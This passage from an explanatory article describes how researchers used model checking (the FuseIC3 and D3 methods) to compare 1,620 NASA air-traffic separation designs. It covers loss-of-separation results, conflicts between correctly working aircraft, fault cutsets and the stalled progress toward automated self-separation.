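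1. FuseIC3 tries the previous model's proof or counterexample on the new model. If it still works, the check is finished almost at once.
2. If not, FuseIC3 builds frames for the new model from the old ones. It tests whether an old frame contains every state that the new model can reach in one step from the frame before.
3. If some states are missing, FuseIC3 finds the clauses that wrongly exclude them and weakens those clauses just enough to let the states in.

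Suppose a clause learned on the old model requires x or y to be true, but the new model can reach a state in which both are false and z is true. FuseIC3 can change the clause to "x or y or z". The new clause allows that state and still rules out every state in which all three are false. The repaired frames contain every state they must contain, so the reuse doesn't make the results less reliable.

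Dureja and Rozier checked 34 safety properties on all 1,620 models. Ordinary IC3 took 2,503 minutes and FuseIC3 took 1,684, about a third less. An existing incremental algorithm, which reuses only the final proof or counterexample, took 2,181 minutes. FuseIC3's speedup over ordinary IC3, calculated separately for each property, had a median of 1.75 and an average of 5.48. The average is much higher because the speedup was very large for a few properties, but the total time is a better guide for an engineer who needs all 34 results. Ordinary IC3 was faster on properties that were trivially true or false, because FuseIC3 takes time to extract information from the previous run.

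In that experiment, FuseIC3 received the models in random order, so each model might have little in common with the one before. Dureja and Rozier, in *Incremental design-space model checking via reusable reachable state approximations* (2021), therefore put similar models next to each other. They measured the similarity J of two models as the number of clauses the models share, divided by the number of different clauses in the two together. Comparing all 1,620 models directly would require 1.3 million comparisons. Instead, a program computed 20,000 numerical fingerprints for each model, in 500 groups of 40. Any one fingerprint is the same for both models with probability J, and the program treated two models as similar if they matched throughout at least one group. The probability of this is

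1 − (1 − J⁴⁰)⁵⁰⁰

For models with a similarity of 0.9, this is more than 99.9%, but at 0.8 it is only about 6%, so the method separates very similar models from less similar ones quite sharply. Ordering the models took about 30 minutes and raised the median speedup to 2.23 and the average to 6.89.

### Skipping unnecessary checks

FuseIC3 makes individual checks faster, while D3 (Discover Design-Space Dependencies), which Dureja and Rozier introduced in 2018, removes some checks. D3 prepares the models and properties, then passes them to an ordinary model checker such as nuXmv.

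D3 first looks for designs that are bound to give the same results. In a design with four GSEPs, for example, the choice of on-board software for SSEPs makes no difference, because there are no SSEPs. D3 fixes the parameters one at a time and generates the resulting model text. If a parameter no longer appears in that text, its value cannot affect the results, so one model can stand for all its values. This reduced the 1,620 models to 1,028.

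D3 then identifies properties whose results follow from those of other properties. For example, a design that never has a predicted LOS in any window never has one in the Near window, and a design that has one in the Near window must also fail the broader property. D3 finds these connections by comparing the formulas in pairs, using the same satisfiability technique that Zhao and Rozier had used to debug their specifications. It checks the property with the most connections first, since that result may determine many others.

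D3 covered 191 of the 346 properties. It left out the 155 CTL properties, as Zhao and Rozier had done in their satisfiability checks. D3 took about three hours to find the connections among the 191, then checked a median of 129 per model. Overall, it produced all the results 4.0 times faster than checking every property on every model. This preparation saves time only for large families of designs, and the threshold for the air traffic models was about 120 models.

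The two methods can be used together, with D3 removing redundant models and FuseIC3 checking the rest. Neither method speeds up the CTL validation or the search for minimal cutsets, the two steps that had taken several hours for the most difficult designs. In *CAREER*, a poster on the unmanned-aircraft project, Rozier (2021) reports that other researchers have extended D3 to probabilistic verification and to reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a system from its specification.

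## What the comparison showed about safety

Gario and colleagues found that 1,251 of the 1,620 designs avoid loss of separation when every component works. The other 369 allow it even when no equipment fails and every agent follows its rules.

### Results with no faults

The team also checked three stricter properties, which forbid even a predicted LOS in the Near, Mid or Far window. Each aircraft mix has 324 designs, and the table shows how many satisfy each property.

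| Aircraft mix | No LOS | No predicted LOS in Near | No predicted LOS in Mid | No predicted LOS in Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GSEPs | 324 | 324 | 324 | 0 |
| 3 GSEPs, 1 SSEP | 244 | 244 | 192 | 0 |
| 2 GSEPs, 2 SSEPs | 212 | 209 | 138 | 0 |
| 1 GSEP, 3 SSEPs | 213 | 210 | 141 | 18 |
| 4 SSEPs | 258 | 252 | 198 | 84 |
| Total | 1,251 | 1,239 | 993 | 102 |

The low numbers in the last column are not a concern, because aircraft receive new Far labels at every shift and two of them can get the same label before anyone has had a chance to respond. All 102 designs that satisfy this property use the non-receptive on-board software, which is assumed to avoid such conflicts. The Mid column is more useful to a designer because it shows that 258 of the designs that avoid LOS sometimes leave a conflict unresolved until it is in the tactical range.

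The totals also count some designs several times. D3 later showed that only 1,028 of the 1,620 are distinct. The 324 designs with four GSEPs reduce to two, and the 324 with four SSEPs reduce to 54, each counted six times. Of the distinct designs, 714 (69%) avoid LOS, compared with 77% of the full 1,620.

To find out which choices were responsible, the team stored the results in a form that links each combination of choices to the properties it satisfies. They then searched for the smallest sets of choices that guarantee a design without LOS. Any one of these choices is enough:

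- All the aircraft are GSEPs.
- The ground always handles tactical separation for SSEPs.
- The ground always handles strategic separation for SSEPs.

Ground control of either the strategic or the tactical range is sufficient, probably because a conflict that begins in the Far window has to pass through both ranges before it becomes an LOS. If the ground clears the Far window, SSEPs should have little reason to disturb the result, because one of the contracts requires an aircraft in charge of its own tactical separation to keep its route unless it predicts a conflict.

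The modelers also gave the ground advantages. SSEPs send it all their plans in each of the 1,620 designs, and its resolutions are correct unless a fault occurs. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a real ground computer would be more reliable than one on board.

A design can avoid LOS without any of the three choices. By the paper's numbers, 1,044 designs include at least one of them, and 207 of the remaining 576 also avoid LOS. The other 369 are the only designs that fail. In all 576, SSEPs handle both kinds of separation themselves, with or without the option of handing over to the ground. Even perfect on-board software does not rule out failure in mixed traffic, because GSEPs do not use it. When the burdening rule requires GSEPs to move, they can interfere with the SSEPs and cause an LOS.

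Self-separation also depends on the information aircraft have about one another. In 2015, Mattarei and colleagues compared two versions of a design with two GSEPs and two SSEPs. When the GSEPs broadcast their Far intentions and the SSEPs sent theirs to the ground, the design had no predicted LOS in any window. When neither group shared its Far intentions, conflicts appeared in the Far window. The SSEPs were responsible for strategic separation but had no information about the GSEPs' planned routes, and the ground did not intervene because no SSEP had requested help. Lewis and colleagues came to a similar view from earlier research on mixed traffic. They held that a self-separating crew's ability to resolve a conflict with a ground-managed aircraft is limited by what the crew knows about that aircraft's route.

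The two model-checking studies differ on one detail. None of the 2016 designs with two GSEPs and two SSEPs kept the Far window free of conflicts, but the better-informed 2015 design did. Gario's team does not discuss the difference. It may come from changes in the model, so the results for the Far window deserve less weight than those for LOS.

### Conflicts between aircraft that work correctly

The counterexamples show how designs fail even when all their parts work. Gario and colleagues discussed some of them with NASA's experts, including two problems researchers already knew about and one new one.

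A side-walk conflict can occur in any design with the simple on-board software. Suppose two SSEPs are both in area 1 and area 2 is free. Each computes a resolution without considering the other, so both move to area 2 and are still in conflict, like two pedestrians who step aside in the same direction. Repeating the procedure may not help, because both aircraft follow the same rule and can keep making the same choice. The team developed the asymmetric software to break this symmetry.

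The asymmetric software can still produce a coincidental conflict, in which two correct resolutions create a new conflict. For example, Aircraft 1 moves away from Aircraft 2 to resolve one conflict, and Aircraft 3 moves away from Aircraft 4 to resolve another, but both move into the same area. With only one communication step before the next manoeuvre, they cannot correct this, and the conflict can reach the Mid window. A second communication step resolves the conflict.

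According to the team, n aircraft need at most log(n) communication steps. The paper does not specify the base of the logarithm, but base 2 fits the example, since log₂ 4 = 2. On that reading, 16 aircraft would need at most four steps. The number of steps would grow slowly with traffic, but the model has no clock, so it cannot show whether even two steps would fit into the time available.

The new problem concerns backup from the ground, an option meant to make self-separation safer:

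1. An SSEP asks the ground for help and hands over its separation.
2. The ground computes a new route for it.
3. The other SSEPs do not know about the handover and still expect the aircraft to behave as an SSEP.

Suppose two SSEPs are in conflict and, under the asymmetric software, Aircraft 1 is supposed to move while Aircraft 2 stays on its route. If Aircraft 1 has just handed over to the ground, and the ground expects Aircraft 2 to move, neither changes course. Both flaws that Zhao and Rozier found in 2012 also involved an aircraft that nobody had told about a change.

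Gario and colleagues report that every design with this backup option allows an LOS unless it uses the non-receptive software. Their own figures show that this is slightly too strong. For instance, if the ground always handles strategic separation, a design avoids LOS even when SSEPs can hand over their tactical separation. There must also be exceptions among the other designs with four SSEPs. Excluding those in which the ground always handles one kind of separation, 78 avoid LOS, but only 72 either lack the backup option or use the non-receptive software. At least six designs with the backup option and ordinary software must therefore avoid LOS, though these may be one design counted six times.

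The problem is still widespread. The ground has no permanent role in separating SSEPs in 576 designs, and 288 of these combine backup with ordinary on-board software. Those 288 designs could account for as many as 282 of the 369 failures.

The team proposed either relaying each request for help to the other aircraft or having the ground's algorithm account for the other SSEPs' predictions of what the requesting aircraft will do. The relayed message could itself go missing, and the algorithm would have to predict the behaviour of every version of the on-board software in use. The team left both remedies for future work, so no model-checking result supports either.

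### How shared routes change the minimal cutsets

Only an analysis that includes faults can show how easily a design fails once something breaks. In their 2015 fault analysis, Mattarei and colleagues included aircraft that cannot fly a new route, loss of contact with the ground, broken ADS-B equipment, and ground or onboard software that fails to produce a correct resolution. They also gave the designs some ability to recover. An SSEP that detects it cannot communicate with the other SSEPs requests support from the ground, and the ground assumes that a silent aircraft will follow its last known intentions.

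The team then counted the minimal cutsets for an LOS with and without the broadcast of GSEPs' Far intentions.

| Aircraft mix | Far intentions shared | Single faults | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GSEPs, 1 SSEP | No | 5 | 15 | 24 |
| 3 GSEPs, 1 SSEP | Yes | 5 | 12 | 33 |
| 2 GSEPs, 2 SSEPs | No | 5 | 16 | 23 |
| 2 GSEPs, 2 SSEPs | Yes | 5 | 12 | 35 |
| 1 GSEP, 3 SSEPs | No | 5 | 15 | 27 |
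| 1 GSEP, 3 SSEPs | Yes | 5 | 12 | 36 |

Sharing increases the number of triples because it adds a safeguard. In the mix of two GSEPs and two SSEPs without sharing, if one aircraft of each type permanently loses contact with the ground, those two faults are enough to cause an LOS between them. With sharing, the SSEP still receives the GSEP's plans over ADS-B and can avoid it. An LOS then requires a fault in the GSEP's ADS-B equipment, either of two faults in the ground's resolutions, or two faults in the SSEP's own software, in addition to the original pair. Sharing therefore replaces that pair with three triples and one set of four.

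A simple calculation, with invented probabilities, shows how much this improves safety overall. Suppose every fault has the same probability p and the faults are independent. For small p, adding up the probabilities of the minimal cutsets gives a good estimate of the chance of an LOS. Ignoring sets of four or more, the estimates for two GSEPs and two SSEPs are:

- Without sharing: 5p + 16p² + 23p³
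- With sharing: 5p + 12p² + 35p³

If p is one in a thousand, the risk is 0.005016 without sharing and 0.005012 with it. Sharing removes a quarter of the pairs but lowers the risk by less than 0.1%, because the five single faults account for almost all of the risk. Eliminating one of those five would lower it by about a fifth.

The result changes if the single faults are much rarer than the others. If each single fault has a probability of one in a million and every other fault stays at one in a thousand, sharing lowers the estimate from about 21 to 17 in a million, a reduction of 19%. Mattarei and colleagues similarly warn that counting cutsets can mislead, since a single failure may be less likely than a double one.

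The team therefore used the cutsets to derive a reliability function, a formula that gives the probability of an LOS for any chosen fault probabilities. Engineers can enter better figures later without repeating the analysis. As an example, the team compared the risk of an LOS between two GSEPs with the risk between two SSEPs. Ground failures affect the GSEPs more, while the SSEPs depend heavily on ADS-B, so which pair is safer depends on the fault probabilities. With the values they assumed, the choice hardly affected the risk, as their graph runs only from 10^−3.69886 to 10^−3.69885, a difference of a few thousandths of one percent.

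Nobody had measured these values. Mattarei and colleagues noted on their slides that the design was still conceptual and the numbers were not yet defined. The calculation also treats faults as independent, which is doubtful when aircraft share equipment or software. Two independent faults that each have a probability of one in 1,000 occur together in one in a million cases. If one in ten of those faults came from a common cause that disabled both components, both would fail in about one in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often.

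### The ground link and ADS-B

Gario and colleagues found that roughly ten of the 95 faults in the extended models of 2016 are single points of failure in more than a thousand designs. Most of the other faults are single points of failure in only a limited number of designs. If the common ones turned out to be likely, designers could concentrate on the designs that avoid them. Making the affected components more reliable would also help, whichever of the thousand designs NASA preferred. The paper does not name these faults, so readers would have to consult the published data to identify the components.

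The team also compared the importance of the two communication networks. They fixed the probability of all other faults at 10⁻⁸ (one in 100 million) and counted the designs whose probability of a loss of separation stayed below 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000).

| Probability of ADS-B faults | Probability of ground-link faults | Designs below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| About 10⁻² | About 10⁻⁸ | More than 800 |
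| About 10⁻⁸ | About 10⁻² | Fewer than 100 |

An unreliable ground link is far more damaging than unreliable ADS-B, but the gap depends partly on which designs NASA selected. Four GSEPs do not need ADS-B to stay apart, and that mix is counted 324 times because duplicates are included. In another 720 designs, the ground always handles at least one kind of separation for the SSEPs. The gap would probably be smaller if NASA had selected more designs that relied on ADS-B alone. The comparison also shows a weakness of the rule that ground control guarantees no LOS. The rule depends on a working ground link, and few designs stayed below the limit when the link was unreliable.

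These results depend on a complete list of minimal cutsets, which is difficult to obtain. Mattarei and colleagues had to correct linked faults and overly broad communication failures in their model. They also found that the choice of unwanted event could hide important causes. They first analysed an LOS between any two aircraft, which gave reasonable results. They then analysed each pair separately, expecting that only faults in those two aircraft or on the ground could cause an LOS between them.

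This turned out to be false in mixed traffic. If SSEPs know that a third aircraft cannot broadcast its intentions, they may change their own behaviour, so a fault in Aircraft 3 can contribute to an LOS between Aircraft 1 and Aircraft 2. The broader analysis had hidden this dependency. The team then made SSEPs' awareness of ADS-B failures optional to study both cases. A short list of cutsets may therefore reflect a safe design or an analysis too coarse to show such dependencies, and analysts need to rule out a coarse analysis before they use the lists to rank designs.

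### What became of the designs

The model-checking study was one of six that NASA funded in its Functional Allocation Project, and Gario and colleagues expected it to "contribute directly to the final system design". FBK reports that NASA discussed and validated the results, but its project page mentions no later use of them. The need for a new system had seemed pressing in 2015, when Mattarei and colleagues opened their paper with a forecast that US airspace would be full by 2025, meaning that controllers could handle no more traffic. They cited a 2007 report by the research organisation MITRE for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

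Progress towards using any advanced separation system was already slow when the studies appeared. In November 2016, Lewis and colleagues wrote that it seemed to have stalled. They cited a 2014 finding by the FAA's Inspector General that the modernisation programme, NextGen, had still not defined how to divide responsibility between air and ground or how much to automate. Almost every advanced design depended on ADS-B and data links between controllers and pilots, which were not yet in wide use.

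Automated self-separation was still only a concept in July 2025. In the NASA report *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*, Wing, Lacher and colleagues (2025) state that US regulations provide no basis for authorising operators to rely on automation to keep aircraft apart, so none of the designs with SSEPs could have been in regular service. They also describe conflict management under existing flight rules as centred on humans, so the fully automatic ground control Erzberger proposed had not replaced controllers either.

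NASA is still interested in the idea, but its emphasis has changed. David Wing and William Cotton, who co-wrote the report, had proposed Autonomous Flight Rules in 2011, when the main concern was the workload of controllers handling airliners. Wing and colleagues are now also considering drones, air taxis and cargo aircraft without a pilot on board. Under their proposal, an operator would show the regulator how well its whole system, including surveillance, communication and navigation, manages conflicts. The regulator would then approve a minimum separation for that operator, which would start large and shrink as evidence accumulated. When two such aircraft met, the larger minimum would apply.

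Side-walk conflicts and the failure of ground backup both arise between aircraft that work as designed, so testing each operator's system alone could miss them. The proposed new standard would, however, cover shared separation and coordination between pairs of aircraft, among other capabilities.
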